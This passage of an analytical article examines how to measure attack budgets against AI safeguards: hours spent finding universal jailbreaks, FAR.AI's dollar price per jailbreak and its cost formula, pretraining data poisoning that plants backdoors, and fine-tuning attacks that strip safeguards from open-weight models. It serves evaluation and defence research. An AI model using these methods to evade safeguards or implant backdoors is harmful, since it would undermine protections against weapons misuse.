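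AISI's testers can also get help that a criminal would not. When they tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the monitoring models' reasoning, which shows why an attempt was blocked. OpenAI also switched off some protections during testing so that AISI could study them separately. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also gave British and American government testers access to its classifiers.

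An outsider of equal skill would probably have needed longer than AISI did with this help. Such help makes sense when the purpose is to find and fix weaknesses quickly, and it is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle. But the time an attack took is hard to interpret unless the tester also states what help the experts had. AISI doesn't name the two models in its 40-fold comparison, and any difference in the access their developers gave would have affected the ratio.

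In other respects, AISI's task is harder than a real attacker's. An attacker who needs one particular answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and may get that answer in minutes from a model whose universal jailbreak takes an expert seven hours to find. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Finally, the measurement ends at the first success, so it doesn't show how many other jailbreaks exist or how long the next one would take after the developer had fixed the reported one. If the next one also took seven hours, the safeguards would probably have many similar weaknesses, whereas 70 hours would mean the fix had made a real difference. Timing tests on successive versions would show this. Government testers have tested successive versions, but they haven't published times for each round. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI and its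 American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, after which Anthropic changed the design.

### Thousands of hours from a crowd

Anthropic calls those classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. They are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic has tested them mostly with large groups of people, whose total hours are hundreds of times AISI's figures. The table also includes two tests of OpenAI's cyber monitoring system.

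| Test | Participants | Total hours | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty programme, 2024 prototype | 183 | over 3,000 (estimate) | 0 |
| Anthropic's public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | about 3,700 (estimate) | 1 |
| Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, January 2026 | – | about 1,700 | 0 |
| OpenAI's campaign on its cyber monitor, 2025–26 | – | 1,375 | 6 |
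| AISI on GPT-5.3-Codex with the same monitor, 2026 | – | about 10 | 1 |

The thresholds differed. In the bounty programme, one jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical as a product. For the public demonstration, Anthropic used a version that refused far fewer. Four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, but only one used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. In tests of the next generation, Anthropic reported one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

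OpenAI required success on all six of its example requests. Of the 21 submissions it received, six met that standard and another 14 worked on at least four of the six requests. It ran a second campaign of 2,151 hours, in which people looked for individual pieces of content that the monitor had wrongly let through and found 132. The two campaigns total 3,526 hours, but only 1,375 of those went into looking for universal jailbreaks.

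Treating all testers' hours as interchangeable gives an average of 229 hours per universal jailbreak for OpenAI's testers, compared with about 10 for AISI. The tests differed in that OpenAI's participants worked with earlier models behind the monitor and AISI's jailbreak was allowed many retries. Still, a 23-fold difference against much the same defence suggests that AISI's testers achieved far more per hour than OpenAI's.

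A crowd's total hours depend heavily on how many people take part. In the public demonstration, the average participant spent about 11 hours. If 339 people each work for 11 hours and one of them then finds a jailbreak, the total is about 3,700 hours. With ten times as many people, the total would be about 37,000 hours, but the successful attack would still have taken 11. The closest equivalent to AISI's figure is the time the successful attacker spent, which can't be calculated from the total.

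The total also mixes skilled and unskilled work. Suppose 200 people each spend 15 hours on a system and find nothing, and only two of them have the skills of AISI's experts. The organiser can truthfully report 3,000 hours of testing, but only 30 of those hours are much evidence of how the system would fare against an expert. The other participants probably spent many of their hours separately trying the same well-known tricks. And if a jailbreak takes 40 hours of continuous work by someone who builds on earlier failures, nobody who stops after 15 hours will find it, however many people take part.

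Crowds do have the advantage of variety, because one person among hundreds may have an idea that would never occur to a small team, as Nasr and colleagues' competition showed. A long, unsuccessful search by a crowd is therefore good evidence that a system has no easily discovered weakness. The result is a censored estimate, meaning a lower bound on the time an attack takes. It shows that this crowd needed more than 3,000 hours in total, but a single expert might still need no more than seven.

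An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, according to SC Media, yet at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it after its release in August 2025. Both could be true, since a jailbreak for one kind of request may not be universal or work on the subjects that OpenAI had defended most heavily. To judge whether the 5,000 hours were reassuring, a reader would need to know who the testers were, how long each worked, and what they were trying to get the model to do.

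Hours of human work are also becoming a less complete measure of effort, because automated search has replaced some of this labour. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

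## Money: the price of finding a universal jailbreak

An automated search takes few hours of human work, but companies charge for every query to their models. A tester can therefore compare models by how much it costs to break them. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, did this in July 2026 for the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paper gives a price of more than $14,200 for those two.

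### The search

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and scripted follow-up questions, most of them adapted from public sources. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. No combination adapts to the target's answers.

The targets received 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half have an obvious harmful purpose.

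Trying every combination on every request and every model would have taken about 2.2 million tests. The researchers used three rounds instead, and treated each combination separately for each model and domain.

| Round | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first round took 240,000 tests, and only the combinations that passed it went on to later rounds. A combination that passed the third round had succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain, which is the paper's threshold for a universal jailbreak. The table counts each combination once, even if it was universal in several domains.

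| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Price, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Each of the two lower prices is an average, the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that testing cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, so most of the difference in price comes from the number of jailbreaks found rather than the cost of the search.

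FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The paper doesn't support this, because its $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Biology was the exception for Gemini too. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97 per cent of the biological ones before the model could answer, but less than 3 per cent of those in the other four domains. SpaceXAI's service blocked at least 80 per cent of the biological requests. A filter on biological requests probably explains much of the difference between biology and the other domains, though other safeguards can evidently have the same effect. OpenAI's service blocked less than 3 per cent of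 the chemical requests at that stage, yet the search found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A price for one attacker

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Appendix B of the paper models an attacker who takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker tries the combination on 103 requests in all, the sample size that a standard calculation gives for telling a success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent. The attacker stops at the first combination that succeeds on 75 per cent of these requests.

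The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × D

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the average chance that a combination passes the short test, and n is the number of combinations. W is the expected number of combinations that pass both tests, which is the sum of their individual chances of doing so. D corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a query costs 5 cents, 10 per cent of 1,000 combinations pass the short test, and W is 20. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination and goes through 1,000 / 20 = 50 combinations. Without the correction, the cost is 17.5 × 50 × $0.05, or about $44.

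The correction raises the price when the successful combinations resemble one another. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of each pair by dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every combination contains. If ten equally good jailbreaks are identical, they count as one and D is 10. If each pair has a similarity of one fifth, the ten count as about 3.6 and D is 2.8, which would raise the $44 in the example to about $123.

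Timm and colleagues reasonably argue that ten copies of one idea make a model less exposed than ten separate weaknesses, but this doesn't change how many attempts the attacker in the formula needs. If ten of 1,000 combinations work, someone who draws them at random will try about 91 on average to find the first, whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more to a developer, who might block all ten at once, and to a tester who wants to know whether another 1,000 combinations would include as many that work.

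The paper also gives the price for an attacker who skips the short test and tries every combination on all 103 requests. Each cell shows the price with the short test, then without it.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102; $719 | $307; $3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136; $838 | $393; $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164; $925 | $316; $1,900 |
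| Cyber | $206; $954 | $581; $6,200 |

Discarding weak combinations early makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper. Both versions of the search use the same model and the same set of attacks, so the saving comes entirely from how well the attacker organises the search.

The price also depends on how it is calculated. The launch statement's lowest figure is $24, for Grok in the cyber domain, apparently calculated by dividing spending by the number of jailbreaks. In the table, however, cyber is Grok's most expensive domain among those where the search succeeded. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok was always the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, but the dollar amounts changed a great deal. The second test could require from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how finely the attacker wanted to measure the success rate, and the price rose roughly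 in proportion.

Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60 to 90 per cent lowered the estimated price, although an attacker would normally expect to pay more for a more reliable jailbreak. The estimate fell partly because the statistical test needs fewer requests at the higher threshold. To that extent, the formula measures the cost of checking a jailbreak rather than finding one.

### When the search finds nothing

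The figure of $14,200 is a censored estimate, meaning a lower bound from a search that ended without a success. For example, suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent trials and all of them fail. If each trial had a success rate of p, the chance of 1,000 failures would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate is therefore below about 0.3 per cent, and a searcher should expect to need at least 333 trials per success. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

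If each trial costs $10, a tester who makes 1,000 failed trials has spent $10,000 and can report a price of more than about $3,300. The bound is always about a third of what the tester spent. Someone who makes 10,000 failed trials on the same model can report more than $33,000, although the model is no harder to break. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the price for the two strongest models "above $14,200 and rising", but the figure will rise only if someone keeps searching.

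The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker may pay less. If each trial has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, one attacker in 34 would succeed within ten trials.

In the paper's version, a trial is a whole combination, which the attacker may have to test on many requests. When no combination works, W in the formula is close to zero, so the cost goes to infinity. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3, the most successes that the rule of three allows. With 1,000 combinations, this again gives 333 combinations per success, which the formula multiplies by the number of queries per combination and the price of a query.

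The published bound is hard to reconcile with this formula. An attacker who skips the short test would need about 333 × 103, or 34,000, queries. One who uses it would need only about 333 × 8, or 2,700, if almost every combination failed that test, so the second attacker's bound should be about a thirteenth of the first's. But the paper gives $14,200 for both, and for every model and domain where the search found nothing, even though query prices differ between models. It doesn't explain why. If $14,200 is correct for the attacker who skips the short test, the formula puts the other attacker's bound nearer $1,100.

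The "hundredfold" gap between models also comes from comparing two different quantities, the average actual spending for Grok and a modelled lower bound for Claude and GPT. If the cost model without the short test is used for all of them, $14,200 is about 15 times Grok's median price across the five domains and a little over four times Gemini's. The real gap could be far larger, since a lower bound doesn't limit how expensive the strongest models are to break. It could also be smaller, because the trials were not really independent. The random combinations came from 23 basic strategies, about 43 for each. If a safeguard recognises one strategy, most of its 43 combinations may fail together and provide little more evidence than a single failure.

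### Whose price it is

The headline prices are for an attacker who combines techniques at random. The red-teamer tried half as many combinations but found about six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and 13 times as many on Gemini. On Grok, three in four of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with one in 16 random ones. On Gemini, almost one in two were universal, compared with one in 56. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience would usually need to try only one or two combinations.

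A single red-teamer chose all 500 combinations, so the difference partly reflects one person's skill. They didn't tailor the combinations to any model or domain, and Timm and colleagues expect that doing so would have produced even more. The two searches' success rates were closely correlated (0.93) across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain. Random search was therefore a good guide to where the safeguards were weak, though it didn't reliably indicate how cheaply an expert could get past them.

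The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. According to the launch statement, a person could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. In the paper, however, the researchers explain that they adapted most of the techniques because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely. A newcomer would have to repeat that work. The $58 doesn't include it, or the risk of losing an account while sending thousands of plainly harmful requests.

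Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's replies, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. None of their attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but we don't know what an adaptive attacker would have to pay. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, although OpenAI may have fixed those before FAR.AI began testing.

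### A judge that misses successes

An automated judge built on GPT-5.4-mini classified each answer as a success or failure by scoring how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked every disagreement. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes.

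These misses make the 75 per cent threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge made errors at the same rates on every kind of answer, a jailbreak that really worked on 75 per cent of requests would score about 58 per cent and fail. It would have to work on about 98 per cent to score 75. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67 per cent on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because strong jailbreaks may produce clearer answers that the judge recognises more often. Still, some of the combinations that Timm and colleagues discarded were probably universal by their definition, and the true prices for Grok and Gemini are probably lower than the published ones.

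The check provides less information about the other two companies. It included 200 answers from older Claude and GPT models, and the reviewers found no real successes among them. That supports the low counts for those companies, but without any successes, nobody could measure how often the judge misses one on their models. The judge also didn't check whether harmful instructions were correct, so a jailbreak could count as universal even if its answers wouldn't work.

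### The Minimal Standard and later results

Timm and colleagues used the same set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered form of these jailbreaks reliably gets it to give usable help with weapons capable of mass casualties or with cyberattacks. The standard calls only for defences that other developers already use in their products, so a developer whose model fails has not matched its competitors' defences. These defences include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its internal activity. A model that passes has resisted cheap, fixed attacks, but according to the launch statement, a pass doesn't certify it as secure.

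A company's score can change quickly between model versions. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the original four models, but it is a launch statement, and updates may appear elsewhere.

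Other testers have published results for newer models, but not in dollars. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance, for each of 54 models, that a single attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In its November 2026 reports, the chance for chemical misuse was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. To convert these figures into a price, we would need to know how the chance of success grows with further attempts and what each attempt costs.

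The security company F5 keeps its own index, which offers a rough check on FAR.AI's ranking. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) showed Claude Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, matching FAR.AI's two extremes. A later table, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 in third place, ahead of Claude Opus 5. The $58 figure applies to Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and could be badly wrong for later versions.

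### Rewards as market prices

FAR.AI's figures estimate what a search costs. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter's "cost to break" instead measures a system's security by the market price at which somebody will supply a new way to break it. A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a weakness, can help reveal that price. If a company offers $5,000 and nobody comes forward, it can raise the offer until somebody does.

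OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. If so, no reward can be compared with FAR.AI's price for jailbreaking Grok or Gemini, the two models it managed to break.

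A claimed reward shows that somebody could break the system and thought the terms made it worth trying. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and a researcher is certain to find one with $5,000 worth of work. Others are also looking, and the company may dispute whether the jailbreak qualifies. If the researcher sees only a 20 per cent chance of being paid, the expected payment is $4,000, which is less than the work costs, so they won't try. The reward then stays unclaimed even though breaking the system costs only a quarter of the $20,000 offered.

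Such disputes do happen. Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but contest how severe the weaknesses are, and don't guarantee that they will act. He leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies and tests models for many developers before release, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in changing it. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also stay silent because a criminal group might value it at more than the reward, or because they want to use it themselves.

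The evidence is much better when the organiser knows roughly how hard people tried, as Anthropic did in its invited bounty programme of 2024. If a company announces only that nobody has claimed its reward, the number of serious attempts could be 1,000 or zero. The rule of three then gives no useful bound, because calculating it involves dividing by the number of trials.

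## Attackers who alter the training data or the weights

The attackers described so far work with the model as its developer built it, but others can change the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the data a developer will use to train a model. An attacker who has the weights, because the developer published them or somebody stole them, can train the model further until its safeguards stop working. Evaluators can measure the budget for either attack in several units, and their choice of unit can reverse the conclusion about which model is safer.

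### Documents or percentages

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a web page may get some of their own text into this training data. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main comparison used half of these models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

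The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack counted as a success if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200.

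The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data shrinks as the data grows. The last column of this table shows how many documents would keep the share at 0.0035 per cent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
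| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The attacker needed about the same number of documents to poison each model, and 250 were enough for both the smallest and the largest. A document count shows this, but a percentage of the training data can mislead in either direction. If an evaluator tests only the smallest model and reports that an attacker needs to control 0.0035 per cent of the data, a reader who applies this percentage to the largest model will expect an attacker to need 5,400 documents, and will conclude that the largest model is about 22 times as hard to poison. If the evaluator instead tests every model and reports the percentage that worked for each, the largest model will look 22 times as easy to poison.

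The poisoned share of the training data also doesn't predict which attacks succeed. An attack using 100 documents failed on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0014 per cent of the data, but one using 250 documents succeeded on the largest model, where they made up about a ninth of that share.

Larger models might learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned documents, but they were also trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison. These two effects could have cancelled out, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Within each size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests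 after a trigger, they needed about as many poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

The number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. The main experiments tested just three counts, so the number could vary between 100 and 250 without changing the headline result. Measurements during training, which Anthropic plots in its own account of the study, are more precise and show that larger models needed, if anything, slightly fewer documents. Gibberish appeared in the smallest model after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and in the two largest after about 100 to 125.

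### Where 250 documents may not be enough

The team tested for a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, straight after pretraining. Developers train a model much further before release, and this training might remove a backdoor. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

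A follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, suggests that harder behaviours need far more documents. They poisoned the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion parameters so that, as an AI agent, it would run a harmful command after a trigger, and then gave it clean assistant training. The agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 20 per cent of test prompts when the data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, but on 1.4 per cent when it contained 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish study.

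Each of these two figures comes from a single training run. A third run, with about 50,000 documents, scored only 0.8 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Their experiments can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separated the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and even 750 could fail when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Chance mattered a great deal near this threshold, where four runs with the same numbers of poisoned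 and clean examples had attack success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

The share of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, so a user would be likely to notice. The attacker in this study is the model's publisher, who controls all the training data. Needing a thousand poisoned examples would therefore hardly limit the attacker, though it would limit an outsider who has to insert them unnoticed.

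Some attackers may want to make a model worse in general, and for them the share is the more natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with an identical model trained without the corruption. The results roughly followed

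Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are fitted numbers. If a is 1, doubling the share doubles the damage, and if a is 2, it quadruples it. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a should generally be 2. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training.

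The units probably differ because clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model learned about the trigger. General corruption affects subjects that clean text also covers, so more clean text can outweigh it.

### Getting the documents into the data

The number of documents an attacker places in the training data does not measure how hard it is to get them there. Anthropic argues that getting documents included was always an attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

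Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of a sample of web pages. When they replaced existing comments in saved copies of those pages, 71.9 per cent of the new text survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that survived the quality filters. The overall chance is

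0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 would have comments, so the budget is much smaller if it counts comments posted instead of pages tried.

The calculation also treats all documents as equal. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for a document in the gibberish study. At those lengths, 250 comments contain about 3 per cent as much planted text as 250 of those documents, and may not be enough to create the same backdoor.

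Graf and colleagues showed that planted text of this kind can affect a model, but they set the amount as a share of all tokens, from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent. The text favoured one company over a competitor. After clean assistant training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the resulting bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. At any given share, the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much planted text, because its training set was larger. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoor survived assistant training better in larger models. Whether a larger model is more robust may therefore depend on the kind of poisoning.

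### Steps, examples and tokens

The developer of an open-weight model can't ban people from using their own copies or filter the messages they send to them. The remaining safeguards are in the weights, and an attacker can try to remove them by fine-tuning the model on harmful material. Tamper resistance is the ability of these safeguards to withstand changes to the weights.

Researchers state the attacker's budget in training steps, examples, tokens or computation. In one step, the training program processes a batch of text and adjusts the weights. If each passage is 2,048 tokens long, 1,000 steps cover about 33 million tokens with 16 passages per batch and about 131 million with 64. A limit of 1,000 steps therefore doesn't determine how much text the attacker can train on unless the batch size and passage length are also given.

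Two attackers with the same number of tokens can also get different results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate (the size of each adjustment), number of steps and training algorithm.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In one comparison, a model trained without this phase scored 61.6 per cent on questions about the knowledge it was supposed to lose, after an attacker had fine-tuned it. With the phase, the score after attack was nearly 26 percentage points lower. Giving resistance more weight in training made the model harder to attack but reduced its general ability.

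Qi and others re-tested TAR in 2024, and another team did so later. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who review this work, both teams found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. Simple variations on the original attacks exposed the weakness, much as adaptive attacks had exposed weak defences for image classifiers.

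Later defences have not done much better. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for tamper resistance, found that current defences added during safety training largely fail under systematic attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports tests of TAR and four other defences against attacks that include directly editing a model's weights or internal activity. These edits require no fine-tuning, so a claim that a defence withstands 1,000 fine-tuning steps doesn't cover them.

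### Ten thousand steps against a filtered model

Defences like TAR try to suppress knowledge that a model already has, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained terms related to dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, chosen as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than a model trained on the unfiltered data, with no apparent loss of general ability.

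The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier defences, which attackers could usually undo within a few hundred steps. One of those earlier defences quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

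Ten thousand steps is a small budget when measured in GPU time or money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say this is "not a very large amount", and that an attacker able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a greater obstacle than computation. The collection that supplied both the fine-tuning documents and the test questions cost its creators more than $200,000, by their own account. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable material, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computation. Stating the budget in steps leaves out this expense, and stating it in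 tokens doesn't distinguish 305 million different tokens from half that number used twice, as happened here.

The tests stopped at 10,000 steps, so they don't show how many more the models could have withstood. Other kinds of fine-tuning might also succeed within 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks would probably recover more of the knowledge, so their results are a lower bound on how badly the models could behave.

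Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers, the method that Nasr and colleagues had defeated with jailbreaks, made this attack harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. However, an attacker who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model.

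Filtering also does not seem to work for every kind of harm. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models more resistant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it gave its own researchers ample resources and measured how dangerous a model they could produce. Tamper-resistance tests usually work the other way, defining a harmful result and looking for the budget an attacker needs to reach it.

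In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

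The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but did not substantially advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level even after training with OpenAI's "field-leading" tools. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

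This design suits open weights because it doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. It measures uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. If the most dangerous version that a well-equipped team can make provides little uplift, it matters less whether removing the safeguards costs $100 or $100,000.

The test still gives only a lower bound on the danger. Someone may find a better way to train the model years later, and nobody can recall the copies. The comparison with existing models can also miss a large total increase in danger. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, all ten can pass.

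Such tests also seem to be rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models comprehensively tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have undergone fine-tuning tests of this kind before release.

### The cost of training from scratch

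Even perfect tamper resistance can't stop every attacker, because one with enough money can train a new model without safeguards. The cost of obtaining a dangerous capability is therefore at most the cost of tampering with the protected model or the cost of training an equally capable one, whichever is lower. If tampering costs $50 million and training a new model costs $2 million, the attacker will train a new model, and improving the safeguards until tampering costs $100 million will make no difference.

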